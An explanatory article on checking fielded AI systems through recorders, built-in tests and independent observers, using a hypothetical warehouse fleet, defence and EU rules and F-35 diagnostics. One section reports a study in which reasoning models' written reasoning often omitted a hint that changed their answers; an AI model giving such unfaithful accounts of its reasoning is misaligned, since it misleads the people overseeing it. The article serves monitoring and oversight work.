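# Built-in tests and independent observers for checking AI systems in use

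## Why AI systems need checks that continue after release

Continuous verification is repeated checking, during use, that a system still meets its stated requirements. Engineers have long made similar checks on machinery because it wears out. Software does not wear out, and developers often just tested it thoroughly before release and then fixed bugs as they were found. This approach works less well for artificial intelligence (AI). The software that steers a vehicle, picks out a target, reads a medical scan or answers a customer's question is now often built with machine learning, in which a training process tunes a model on examples and nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following. Such a model can pass every test its builders set and still fail later, because its inputs, software or surroundings have changed, or because it meets a case that nobody tried.

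A fielded system is one in real use, rather than under development or on a test range. Testers on a range choose the situation and know the right response in advance, but in the field they cannot choose the situation and may learn the right response late or never. Much of the difficulty of checking a fielded system comes from this shortage of ground truth, the correct answers used to judge outputs.

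### Fifty vehicles in a warehouse

In a hypothetical warehouse, fifty driverless vehicles carry goods among human workers. Each vehicle has a camera and a neural network, a learned model whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical settings. The network has to detect people so that the vehicle slows or stops. The fleet encounters people 10,000 times a day, and the network fails to detect one person in 1,000, so it misses ten people a day, or one per vehicle every five days. Most of these misses cause no harm, because the worker steps aside or the vehicle was already about to turn.

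Suppose the builder had tested the network on 1,000 encounters before release. The expected number of failures would have been one, and the chance of seeing none about 37 per cent. The fleet has that many encounters in a tenth of a day. So even if nothing changes, the fleet will run into failures that a modest test had a fair chance of missing. A larger test would solve this problem, but not others.

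### Why a good test result does not carry over

Testers can vouch for a system across all the situations it may meet either by trying every one or by trying some and generalising to the rest. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit body that does research for the US government, rules out trying every situation for most systems that make decisions, because the number of possible situations grows astronomically. Generalising works only if testers understand what drives the system's behaviour. Aircraft testers understand aerodynamics, so they can fly near the edges of an aircraft's limits and infer that it is safe in between. For decision-making software, the study compares a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots at approaching enemies. The two do much the same job, but the mine worries testers far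 less because everyone knows what sets it off and can infer that it will not distinguish valid targets from invalid ones. Until testers find out how the robot picks targets and gauges their distance, a good result in one place supports few conclusions about how it will behave in another.

Reading the code does not fill the gap. In an earlier IDA paper, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) compare how a learned model turns input into output to a hunch, with no procedure anyone can trace. The model's faults often lie in its training data. They mention image-analysis systems that had learned to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. A line-by-line code review would probably not have exposed this, nor would a test on more photographs with the same lighting differences.

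The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a related weakness in statistical test planning. Standard designs test a system at chosen points and interpolate, assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between them. Learned models often violate this assumption. A very small change in input can produce a sharply different output, and regions of bad performance may be scattered through the ordinary operating range instead of lying along its edges. Conventional systems also have abrupt changes in behaviour, but engineers know where to look for them. For example, aircraft behave abruptly near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links degrade sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes occur, so a warehouse tester who finds the network reliable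 at three metres and at five cannot infer that it is reliable at four.

Testing before release is still useful, and there are better methods than a plain sample of cases. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends automated searches for inputs that make a model fail, and mathematical techniques that can sometimes bound its worst errors. Porter and colleagues argue that designers should build systems whose decisions testers can follow, because understanding a system reduces how much testing it needs. These seem to be the best answers to the worry about untested conditions, and designers who can use them should. But formal proofs, as Haugh and colleagues point out, work only for systems of limited size and cover only some of the properties that matter, and any later change to the system may invalidate them unless someone redoes them.

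### Drift and updates

Even if the warehouse network was as good at release as its test suggested, the test covered only one version of the software in one setting.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can degrade performance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that models in use will meet conditions absent from their training data. This is a strong claim, but it is hard to dispute for a system that operates in an open environment.

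In the warehouse, drift could start in winter, when the worker in one encounter out of twenty wears a dark padded coat of a kind missing from the training pictures. Suppose the network fails to detect one in fifty of these people. The 500 coat encounters a day then produce ten failures, and the other 9,500 produce 9.5 at the old rate. The daily total nearly doubles, to 19.5, although the software has not changed and performance is the same as before in 95 per cent of encounters. An engineer who reran the release test would get the old passing score. In the other kind of drift, the correct answers change even though the pictures do not. For example, if the site puts up a glass partition, a person standing behind it may look much as before but no longer counts as being in the vehicle's path.

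A change in the mix of familiar cases can also make an accuracy figure measured before release misleading. Porter and colleagues give the example of a mine detector tested on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It flags 99 of the mined routes and passes 95 of the clear ones, so its accuracy in the test is 97 per cent. Mines are rarer on real roads. If one route in ten is mined, a warning from the same detector is right 69 per cent of the time, and if one in a hundred is mined, it is right 17 per cent of the time.

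People also change AI systems on purpose. Owners replace cameras, add data feeds and install retrained models, and after each change the old evidence no longer fully applies to the system in use. A few systems keep learning while they work. Haugh and colleagues note that testers of such a system must predict what it might become as well as measure what it is. Porter and colleagues advised the Department of Defense not to pursue such systems for now, because continuous learning means continuous change, which may be for the worse. They preferred to save novel experiences from the field, check the data, retrain at intervals and test each new version before release. Their plan still depends on checks after release, since someone has to collect the experiences and identify the novel ones.

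### What each part of the remedy catches

Checking an AI system in use takes a recorder, a built-in test and an observer. The recorder is the part of the system that stores its inputs, internal states, outputs and actions as evidence for later checking. The built-in test is also part of the system, which runs the test on itself by feeding in cases whose right answers the designers already know and comparing its outputs with those answers. The observer is a person or program that judges the system's behaviour from outside the component being checked, using real events for which nobody has prepared an answer. None of the three is enough alone, as a few hypothetical failures from the warehouse show.

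Dust slowly clouds the camera lenses. The network still detects people and the vehicles still stop, but later. Over six weeks, the average distance at which the network first detects a person falls from 6.0 metres to 5.2. Supervisors on the floor notice nothing, because each individual stop is within the rules. The vehicles also pass the built-in test every morning, because it sends stored pictures straight into the network and bypasses the lens. The trend appears only in the recorder's data, and someone finds it by comparing the distances over the six weeks.

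A different fault occurs in one vehicle overnight, when a memory error corrupts some of its network's numerical settings. Before the shift, the vehicle runs its built-in test on 200 stored pictures of people. A healthy copy of the network detects all 200, but this one detects 171, so the vehicle stays parked. An observer could not have caught the fault by then, because the vehicle had not yet met anyone and its recorded outputs from the empty aisle overnight were all correct.

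Later a worker crosses an aisle behind a wide sheet of cardboard. The network classifies the aisle as clear, and the vehicle passes within arm's length of him. The built-in test has no picture like this because nobody had thought of one. The recorder stores the event as a clear aisle, as it does for all ten people the network misses each day, so the record looks the same as when the aisle really is clear. Only a supervisor who saw what happened, or a second sensor with its own software, can show that a person was there.

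That report gives engineers ground truth. They can use it to find the right seconds in the recording, work out what went wrong and add the picture to the built-in test, so each part makes the others more useful. In an arrangement called runtime assurance, a software observer can also transfer control from the unproven component to a simpler, trusted one. Whether it reports or intervenes, the observer must be independent to be useful, because a second sensor fooled by the same cardboard would miss the same error.

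### From avionics to AI

Aircraft electronics commonly run a built-in test when the crew switches them on, and many keep testing themselves in flight, which helps mechanics find the unit that needs replacing. These tests check for broken parts, but not whether a working unit has made a sensible decision. Aviation mostly left that judgment to the crew.

In a 2018 paper for a US–British exchange on AI and autonomy, Haugh and colleagues listed ten challenges for testers, including the measurement of "machine thinking" and the changes that systems undergo after fielding. They describe cognitive instrumentation, which measures the internal states of the software that makes the decisions, much as hardware engineers measure temperature, pressure, voltage and torque inside a machine. Engineers can use this instrumentation only for testing or leave it in the finished design to monitor the system as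 it runs. They acknowledge that noticing when a vehicle has misread its surroundings is harder than stopping it when it is about to hit something, and that the fail-safe mechanism also needs verification.

Two years later, Porter and colleagues shifted the emphasis from measurement to data, arguing that systems should record data about themselves through infrastructure that designers build in from the start. Human note-takers could not keep pace or see the intermediate steps of a computation. The recordings can also give testers evidence from exercises and real missions, which they had mostly been unable to use.

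Institutions were slower to accept testing after release. According to the National Academies, the Air Force had traditionally put a system through engineering trials, then trials under realistic conditions, and then into service, with a final milestone marking the end of testing. The National Academies called continuing to test a system in operation a "fundamental departure" from this practice, one for which the Air Force was not ready. By 2025, the vocabulary of the IDA papers had become official. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends cognitive instrumentation, runtime assurance and continuous testing, among other methods, and names opaque AI components as a cause of unknown performance in untested scenarios.

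### What US defence rules now require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets binding rules for operational testing (trials of whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions) of AI-enabled and autonomous military systems. It states that such testing "must extend into operations and sustainment", meaning the years of service and upkeep. Each programme needs a monitoring plan that detects changes in the system's design or environment, and its manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test organisations must enable timely detection of drift in the data and support ways of governing the system in service, such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual leaves each programme to decide how large a change should count and how soon an alert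 should come.

The manual covers less than its title suggests. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which includes large language models. The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) promised an update once test procedures for these types of AI had matured, but none had appeared by July 2026. The department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the manual's original date and showed no amendment.

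The manual would cover the warehouse network if it belonged to an army depot, but not a language model that dispatched the vehicles. The 2025 guidebooks do little to fill this gap. The one on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, and the one on AI-enabled systems defers most of its treatment of generative models to later editions. It does explain that generative models are hard to test because people use them for tasks far from anything their builders trained them for. A tester therefore has to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the specified task. Someone designing checks for a fielded language model can borrow the reasoning in these documents but will find few procedures to follow.

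## What the system should record about itself

The supervisor's report recorded when and where the vehicle passed the worker behind the cardboard. To find the cause, engineers also need the camera's pictures, what the network computed from them and what the vehicle did next. Porter and colleagues call the means of collecting such evidence a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", which covers the instruments inside the software and the whole pipeline that carries their data to testers and developers. They want it to be a formal requirement for virtually every military system that makes decisions, because software programmes that improvised their data handling, or left it until the system was mature, have ended in chaos.

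### Why people cannot keep the record

Suppose an observer writes, "Worker crosses aisle 4, good light, five metres away." During that crossing, the network received ten pictures a second, each holding about 200 kilobytes of data. Another crossing could fit the same note but differ in shadows, glare or the angle of the worker's body, and the network might detect one worker and miss the other. Porter and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the software always gives the same output for exactly the same input. To someone working from the notes, the software's behaviour looks random, and they can neither reproduce a failure reliably nor find out which feature of the scene caused it. Adding more observers would not help, because their notes would also leave out the details that affect detection.

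Detailed records matter because any decision rule fails sometimes. After a failure, engineers need to know whether a good rule met a rare hard case or the rule itself is bad. A good rule may need no change. If the rule is bad, adding training data without knowing why it failed may not fix it, and may damage behaviour that was sound. Engineers need to examine successes too, because some are luck. For example, a vehicle might stop for a worker only because it mistook the pallet beside him for a wall.

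### Inputs, outputs and the steps between them

A useful recorder stores at least what the system received and what it did, with times and the software version. Haugh and colleagues also wanted cognitive instrumentation, which measures the system's internal states. Once testers have ruled out a broken sensor, they need these measurements to tell whether the fault lay in perceiving the surroundings, reasoning about them or selecting an action, and whether it came from a coding error, an inadequate algorithm or bad training data. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends capturing sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its environment and the path that led to each decision.

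The design determines how much of this a person can understand. A modular warehouse vehicle might have separate components for detecting people, tracking them from picture to picture, predicting where they will walk and setting the speed. The data passing between these components have plain meanings, such as "person, 5.4 metres ahead, moving left", so the designer knows where to attach the instruments. In the cardboard incident, the list of detected people would be empty, which places the fault in detection or the camera. If the list had contained the man and the vehicle had still driven on, engineers would look at the later components.

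A single network that turned pictures directly into steering and braking would have no such places. The recorder could store the millions of numbers inside it, but nobody would know in advance which mattered. Haugh and colleagues describe the problem as finding a minimal sufficient set of measurements. A complete description of the internal state is too complex to understand, and too small a selection explains nothing. Researchers can now read some properties off a network's internal numbers by training small classifiers, called probes, to recognise them, but a designer still has to choose which property to look for. This difficulty adds to Porter and colleagues' case for designs that testers can follow. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that instrumentation alone may not make an AI component understandable.

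Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing which internal values to record. If they have the exact input and the exact version of a network, they can run the input through again and recompute every internal value later. Replay can also expose a hardware fault. In the vehicle where a memory error corrupted the network's settings, a healthy copy of the network would find people in pictures for which the recorded output showed none. But replay fails if the software uses random numbers that the recorder didn't store, or if its output depends on earlier pictures that are gone. It can also mislead if someone has compressed the pictures further to save space, because small differences in the input may change a learned model's output a lot. If a recorder discards the inputs, it must save the useful internal states at the time, because nobody can recover them later.

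Porter and colleagues also want some systems to record decisions they did not carry out. A system cleared only for low-risk tasks would record what it would have done with functions it is not yet allowed to use, and testers would compare those choices with what actually happened before allowing it to do more. For example, a warehouse vehicle limited to walking pace could record the faster speed it would have chosen near each worker.

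### What a language-model agent should log

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out through "tools", such as a database query or a command to a machine. An agent that dispatches the warehouse's vehicles might send one into an aisle closed for repairs. The model may have ignored a notice that the aisle was closed. The map tool may have returned yesterday's map. Or the agent may have had permission to override closures when it should not have. Each cause needs a different fix, and the final command alone is not enough to identify the cause.

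Engineers can tell them apart if the log contains

- the exact model version and its settings, since a supplier may change the model behind an unchanged product name;
- the full text that the model received at each step, including standing instructions and any documents that the software retrieved;
- every tool call with its details, and the result that came back;
- the permissions in force at that moment, and any human approval.

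The log also has to keep the model's outputs, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and the same prompt may not produce the same answer again. Full text takes little space. If the dispatcher takes 5,000 steps a day and each involves 80 kB of text, the log grows by 400 MB a day, far less than a single vehicle's cameras produce in an hour. The model's internal states are harder to get, because a firm that rents a model over the internet normally cannot see them and only the supplier could record them.

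*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors records too little when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was meant to decide or check. It proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each time a person exercised oversight, each attempt to correct a misunderstanding, and who owned the final decision. In the warehouse, this would show whether the shift manager had approved the route or had assumed that the agent no longer needed approval. The paper's examples are an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot. Neither tests whether such logs improve investigations, but the extra entries are few and small, so a designer has little reason to leave them out.

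### Why a system's own explanation is weak evidence

Even if a system reports its reasons, testers still need to check those reports against its internal states. Haugh and colleagues thought such explanations were promising but pointed out that the component that produces them is itself software that can be wrong. For example, a vehicle might display "stopped for person" whenever it stops near a worker. If its recorded detections at one of those stops include only a pallet, the display is false, and the vehicle might not have stopped for the worker alone.

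Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be plausible and still omit what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

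A recorder should therefore store the system's stated reasoning as one more output. To test whether that reasoning reflects what caused a choice, engineers can measure internal states where they have access to them. Otherwise, they can change the suspected cause and run the case again. Suppose the dispatcher's reasoning cites the shortest route, and its choice stays the same in repeated runs. If the choice changes when engineers delete a sentence about a manager's preference, the explanation was incomplete.

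### From the vehicle to the archive

Porter and colleagues want programmes to plan for collecting, collating, transmitting and storing the data before the system exists, and to secure each step.

The first step in collecting data is deciding what to record. They advise recording almost everything early in testing, when nobody knows which variables matter, and keeping only a core set once the system is fielded. Engineers must be able to add variables back after an update or an accident. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on logging for AI systems, similarly assumes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. It also cautions that logging costs money and can slow the system down. On a vehicle that must brake within a fraction of a second, the recorder should not take computing time from the person detector.

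Collating means putting data from different sources into one sequence. If a vehicle is moving at 2 metres a second and the clocks on its camera and brake differ by half a second, the record misplaces the start of braking by a metre. For this reason, the ISO/IEC draft requires documentation to justify how accurate the timestamps are. The system also has to record the software version with the data. When a fleet is halfway through an update, some vehicles run the old network and others run the new one, and mixing their results would hide a fault in either.

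Transmission may limit a fleet more than disk space does. The warehouse vehicles run for 20 hours a day and have four hours on their chargers to send their data. The draft requires documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as full storage. When its storage fills up, a vehicle could overwrite its oldest data, keep running without recording, or stop. Overwriting is usually sensible if the vehicle first protects any clip that an investigation needs. Running without recording is dangerous if nobody notices, so the vehicle should at least send an alert.

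### A storage budget for the fleet

The warehouse example has so far assumed one camera per vehicle, but a vehicle might need four to cover every side. If each camera takes ten 200 kB pictures a second, the four produce 8 MB a second, or 576 GB in a 20-hour day. The network's detections take up far less space, about 20 kB a second per vehicle. As a compromise, the recorder can store all the detections and up to twenty 30-second video clips per vehicle per day, taken around notable events such as hard braking.

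| What the recorder keeps | One vehicle, one day | Fleet of 50, one day | Fleet, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All video | 576 GB | 28.8 TB | 5,270 TB |
| All detections | 1.4 GB | 72 GB | 13 TB |
| Twenty 30-second clips per vehicle | 4.8 GB | 240 GB | 44 TB |
| Detections and clips together | 6.2 GB | 312 GB | 57 TB |

The compromise needs about 1 per cent of the space that all the video would need. The whole fleet can send it during the four hours of charging over a connection of about 170 megabits a second, which ordinary office equipment can handle. Sending all the video in that time would take 16 gigabits a second.

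Recording only triggered clips reduces the amount of data stored, but it leaves out the failures that matter most. Hard braking triggers a clip because the vehicle has reacted to something. When the network misses a person, the vehicle does not react, so no clip starts unless someone or another system detects the miss. A reviewer who saw only the clips could wrongly conclude that the fleet sometimes brakes too hard but never overlooks anyone.

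Taking some clips at random moments removes this bias but catches few misses. If four of the twenty clips are random, they cover two minutes of a 20-hour day, or one part in 600. At ten misses a day, the fleet would capture about one every 60 days, and someone would have to watch the clips to find it. Better triggers help more. The recorder could save a clip when the network first detects a person at close range, since it should have detected that person earlier, or when another sensor's readings conflict with the camera's.

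Temporary storage on each vehicle may be the best value. A one-terabyte disk holds nearly 35 hours of full video, which the recorder continually overwrites. If the supervisor reports the cardboard incident during the same shift, engineers can still retrieve the original video, even though nothing triggered a clip. If the report arrives a week later, the video will be gone. The continuous detections remain useful for as long as the owner keeps them, especially for statistical work on slow changes such as dust on the lenses.

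### Making tampering visible

After an injury, several parties may have a motive to alter the record, including the vehicles' operator and manufacturer. Designers can make alterations detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. On its own, a hash chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the recorder, because they can alter an entry and recompute the fingerprints from that point on. Deleting the most recent entries can also go unnoticed, because the shorter chain still looks valid.

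Digital signatures make forgery harder. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check without the key. If the key is kept in a separate chip, someone who copies the log elsewhere cannot sign an altered version, although an intruder in control of the vehicle may be able to make the chip sign false entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a logger that derives a new key after each entry and erases the old one, while a trusted computer elsewhere keeps the starting key. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key, so cannot rewrite earlier entries without detection.

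Copies held elsewhere are another defence against tampering, and they can be small. If each vehicle sends its latest 32-byte fingerprint to an outside party once a minute, that makes 1,200 fingerprints a day, or 38 kB. Anyone who later alters or deletes an entry more than a minute old creates a mismatch with the outside copy. The fingerprints cannot restore lost data, so important clips also need full copies stored off the vehicle.

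The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checking as ensuring that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering. Cryptography ensures only that tampering can be detected. When the network missed the man behind the cardboard, the recorder logged the aisle as clear, and an intact chain of signed fingerprints would prove only that this false entry had not changed since. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the recorder never logged. Requiring the recorder to write something every second makes it obvious when the recorder has stopped working, but not when it is working and misses events because its trigger is set too high.

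### What the law requires systems to record

Existing laws differ mainly in what people are meant to learn from each record. In the United States, the federal regulation 49 CFR Part 563 covers the event data recorders that most new cars carry, but it doesn't require makers to fit them. The recorder saves data such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag timing when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Recorders originally had to cover the five seconds before the crash at two samples a second. In December 2024, the road-safety agency adopted an amendment extending this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second.

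That is useful for reconstructing a collision between cars, but the rule would fail badly in the warehouse. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres a second (7.2 km/h) could hit a worker and stop immediately without reaching the threshold. Even a harder crash would leave no record of whether the software had detected anyone.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It requires a separate recorder for automated driving, which stores when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or had a severe failure. In many cases it also stores the reason. An investigator can use this record to establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system failed to detect an obstacle.

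Winfield and Jirotka made a broader proposal in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused harm. Of these models, theirs is closest to the infrastructure that Porter and colleagues recommend. It also depends on internal states that someone can interpret, and it serves mainly to investigate known accidents, while most of the warehouse misses harm nobody and prompt no investigation.

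The European Union's approach is the least specific. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the supplier and the organisation that uses it. The article specifies what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. These must log the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

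Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, says otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months of logs would cover the six-week decline caused by dust on the lenses, but might not be enough to reveal a slower change or one that returns every winter.

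None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, amendments moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Listed systems on the market before the start date must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

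Article 12 may not apply to the warehouse vehicles at all. Their person detector is clearly a safety component, even under the amendments' narrower definition, but the amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where, as Orrick notes, fewer obligations apply. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 separately requires makers to enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions by control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, and to provide for keeping that data for a year. It is debatable whether a network that stays fixed between updates counts as self-evolving, but a prudent designer would assume that it does.

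Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to choose which events to log according to risk and to document their reasons. Its triggers for logging include software errors, unusual inputs, drift and human intervention. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet final. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, had just gone out for comment, with publication planned for May 2027, about six months before the first legal deadline. Developers who wait for the finished text will have little time to change a recorder that ought to be part of the original design.

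### Privacy and security objections

A fleet that stores all its video films the warehouse staff for 20 hours a day, and workers may reasonably fear that managers will use the recordings to time their breaks. Storing only the clips reduces the saved video to ten minutes per vehicle per day. Blurring faces before storage may change the network's result on replay, because the blurred picture is no longer what the network received. One workable compromise is to keep original pictures briefly, under encryption and for safety investigations only, and to keep the detections for longer. The detections contain positions and no faces, though a manager with a shift roster could sometimes still work out who was where. The employer can at least bar its own managers from using the recordings for discipline, but outsiders' rights to the data raise further questions.

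The same problem is less visible with a language-model agent, whose prompts and tool results may contain customers' addresses, medical details or passwords. Software can replace these with placeholders before writing the log entry, ideally using the same placeholder each time an item appears so that engineers can still follow the sequence of events. Passwords never need to be in the log. Removing other details may destroy evidence, so the entry should show that something is missing.

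Security is a stronger reason for caution about detailed records. Porter and colleagues warn that an adversary who can read the data may be able to partly reverse-engineer the system. A log of what a weapon's network fails to recognise, for example, would show an adversary how to hide from it. An adversary who can write to the data could do more lasting harm by corrupting the examples used to retrain or evaluate later versions. Encryption and strict limits on access reduce the risk that an adversary reads the data, while signatures and off-board copies help protect it against later alteration. These risks do not justify giving up the recorder, because without it the owner would know less about the system's weaknesses than a patient adversary watching from outside.

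The instruments can also give an attacker a way into the system. Porter and colleagues suggest running them in reverse to feed artificial inputs to the software during training exercises, and they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the same path. A warehouse vehicle needs such a path for its morning test on stored pictures, so the designer cannot remove it. A hardware interlock could restrict the path to times when the vehicle is parked with its drive motors off.

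## Tests built into the system

An interlock that blocks stored pictures while a vehicle is moving also limits when the vehicle can test itself. Aircraft designers have long worked under the same constraint, because some tests disturb the equipment they check. They design built-in tests to run in three modes.

A power-up test runs when someone switches the equipment on. The equipment has no other work yet, so the test can take it over, for example by writing a pattern to every part of its memory and reading it back. A continuous test runs in the background during use and must not interrupt the real work, so designers usually limit it to simple checks, such as whether a voltage is in range or a sensor is still sending data. An initiated test runs when a mechanic requests it, often to confirm a repair. It can take much longer and may need someone to move a control or hold up a target.

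The warehouse vehicle should run the test on 200 stored pictures at power-up, which takes 20 seconds at ten pictures a second. While moving, it can check that new pictures keep arriving from each camera and that the network's settings have not changed. After replacing a camera, a technician can request a test in which the vehicle has to detect a dummy at measured distances. Without the continuous checks, if a memory error occurred five minutes after the power-up test, the vehicle could drive with a corrupted network for almost 20 hours. Checking the settings every ten minutes would cut that to about ten minutes.

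### Detection, isolation and false alarms

Engineers judge a built-in test by how many real faults it detects, how often it traces a detected fault to the part that needs replacing, and how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose the warehouse fleet has 100 real faults in a year and its tests detect 95 of them, a fault detection rate of 95 per cent. If the tests identify the right part in 76 of those 95 cases, the fault isolation rate is 80 per cent.

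False alarms are more confusing, because engineers measure them in two ways. If the tests also raise 25 false alarms in a year, these make up 21 per cent of the year's 120 alarms. The fleet runs for 365,000 vehicle-hours a year, so there is also one false alarm every 14,600 vehicle-hours. The owner can use the hourly rate to work out how much work false alarms cause, while a mechanic can use the percentage to judge how far to believe a particular alarm. The percentage rises as real faults become rarer, even if the test has not changed.

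### What the F-35's diagnostics achieved

The F-35, a US fighter aircraft that diagnoses many of its own faults, has raised far more false alarms than its specification allows. Capaccio's *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon* describes a February 2024 report by the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The report found that the diagnostic system raised one false alarm an hour, against a requirement of one per 50 hours. At that rate, the warehouse fleet would have 1,000 false alarms a day, and even the required rate would give it 20. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, replied that almost 90 per cent of its components performed better than required. This reply does not address the false alarms, which occur when components are working.

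The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) obtained the declassified report, and its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes the test office's explanation. Before operational testing began, the programme had added software filters to stop false alarms from generating repair orders, but many still got through. New software and hardware versions tended to produce new false alarms, and the filters lagged behind the updates.

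Ignoring whatever alarms appear after an update would be risky. In a related assessment of later F-35 software, DOT&E (2024) found that new versions often destabilised functions introduced in earlier ones. Some of the new alarms could therefore be true, and a filter that removed them all would hide real faults.

The other measure of false alarms also looked bad. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, maintainers told Congressman Michael Turner and his colleagues during a visit to an air base that the F-35's maintenance software had a false-positive rate of 80 per cent. This figure comes from a politician's account of what he was told, so it deserves less weight than the test office's. But if four in five alarms were false, a mechanic who ignored one would usually have been right.

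Fault isolation was also weak, at least in the aircraft's earlier years. In 2016, its troubleshooting software gave mechanics an effective list of likely causes only about 70 per cent of the time. When such software identifies the wrong part, mechanics may remove a working part, wait for a replacement and then find that the fault is still there.

### Testing a learned network

A learned network's numerical settings sit in memory that can fail, and the network runs on a processor that can produce errors. The simplest check is to compute a fingerprint of the settings with a hash function and compare it with the fingerprint taken at release. A network with 50 million settings of two bytes each occupies 100 MB, which an ordinary processor can fingerprint in about a second. The vehicle should fingerprint the copy in working memory, because the file on its disk may be intact even when the copy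 in use is corrupted.

Stored pictures with known answers test more of the machine than the fingerprint does, because the processor has to do the same calculations as in real use. They can expose a faulty processor even when the settings are intact. But 200 pictures might not reveal a corrupted setting that matters only for unusual scenes, so the vehicle needs the fingerprint as well.

The picture test is more sensitive if it compares the network's full outputs instead of counting detections. A slightly damaged network might still detect all 200 people but give one of them a confidence of 0.91 where a healthy copy gives 0.97. On some chips, parallel calculations finish in varying order, which changes the last digits of the outputs, so engineers must allow a small tolerance. They can set it by running the test many times on healthy vehicles.

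These exact comparisons would cause a burst of false alarms after every update, much as on the F-35. A new network has a new fingerprint and gives slightly different outputs, so the whole fleet would fail its test the next morning unless someone had replaced the expected values. The new values could easily be generated automatically from the new network, but if that network fails to detect the person in picture 37, the file will list "no person" as the correct answer. The test should therefore keep two sets of answers: exact outputs, replaced with each version, and a fixed set of labels written by people.

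Neither check involves the camera, which is why dusty lenses passed the morning test in the warehouse. A printed target on the wall opposite each charger would allow the vehicles to test their cameras. Each night, the vehicle would photograph the target from a known distance and measure the contrast between its black and white squares, which falls as dust builds up on the lens. Someone would have to keep the target clean, or every vehicle that uses that charger would report a dirty lens.

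Together, the results help locate a fault. If the fingerprint is wrong, the fault is probably in memory. If the fingerprint is right but the system gives wrong answers on the stored pictures, the fault is more likely in the processor or the surrounding software. If only the wall target fails, a technician should first check for dirt on the camera lens or the target.

### Consistency tests

Tests with known answers require someone to label every picture, but consistency tests need no labels. A consistency test changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. If the network finds a person one metre to the left in a picture, it should find the same person one metre to the right in the mirror image. If the picture is darkened slightly, the network should still find everyone it found before. For the language model that dispatches the vehicles,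 swapping the names of two identical vehicles in the same place should swap their names in the answer and change nothing else.

If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both may still be wrong. Suppose the network misses 2 per cent of people in single pictures. If mirroring made the misses independent, the two versions would disagree about 4 per cent of the time. If the network missed the same people in both versions, they would never disagree, and the network would get a perfect score on the test. The network would probably miss the man behind the cardboard in both versions, because mirrored cardboard hides him just as well.

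The designer must also be sure that the expected relation holds. For example, mirroring a picture of a one-way aisle reverses its arrows, so a component that reads floor markings should give a different answer.

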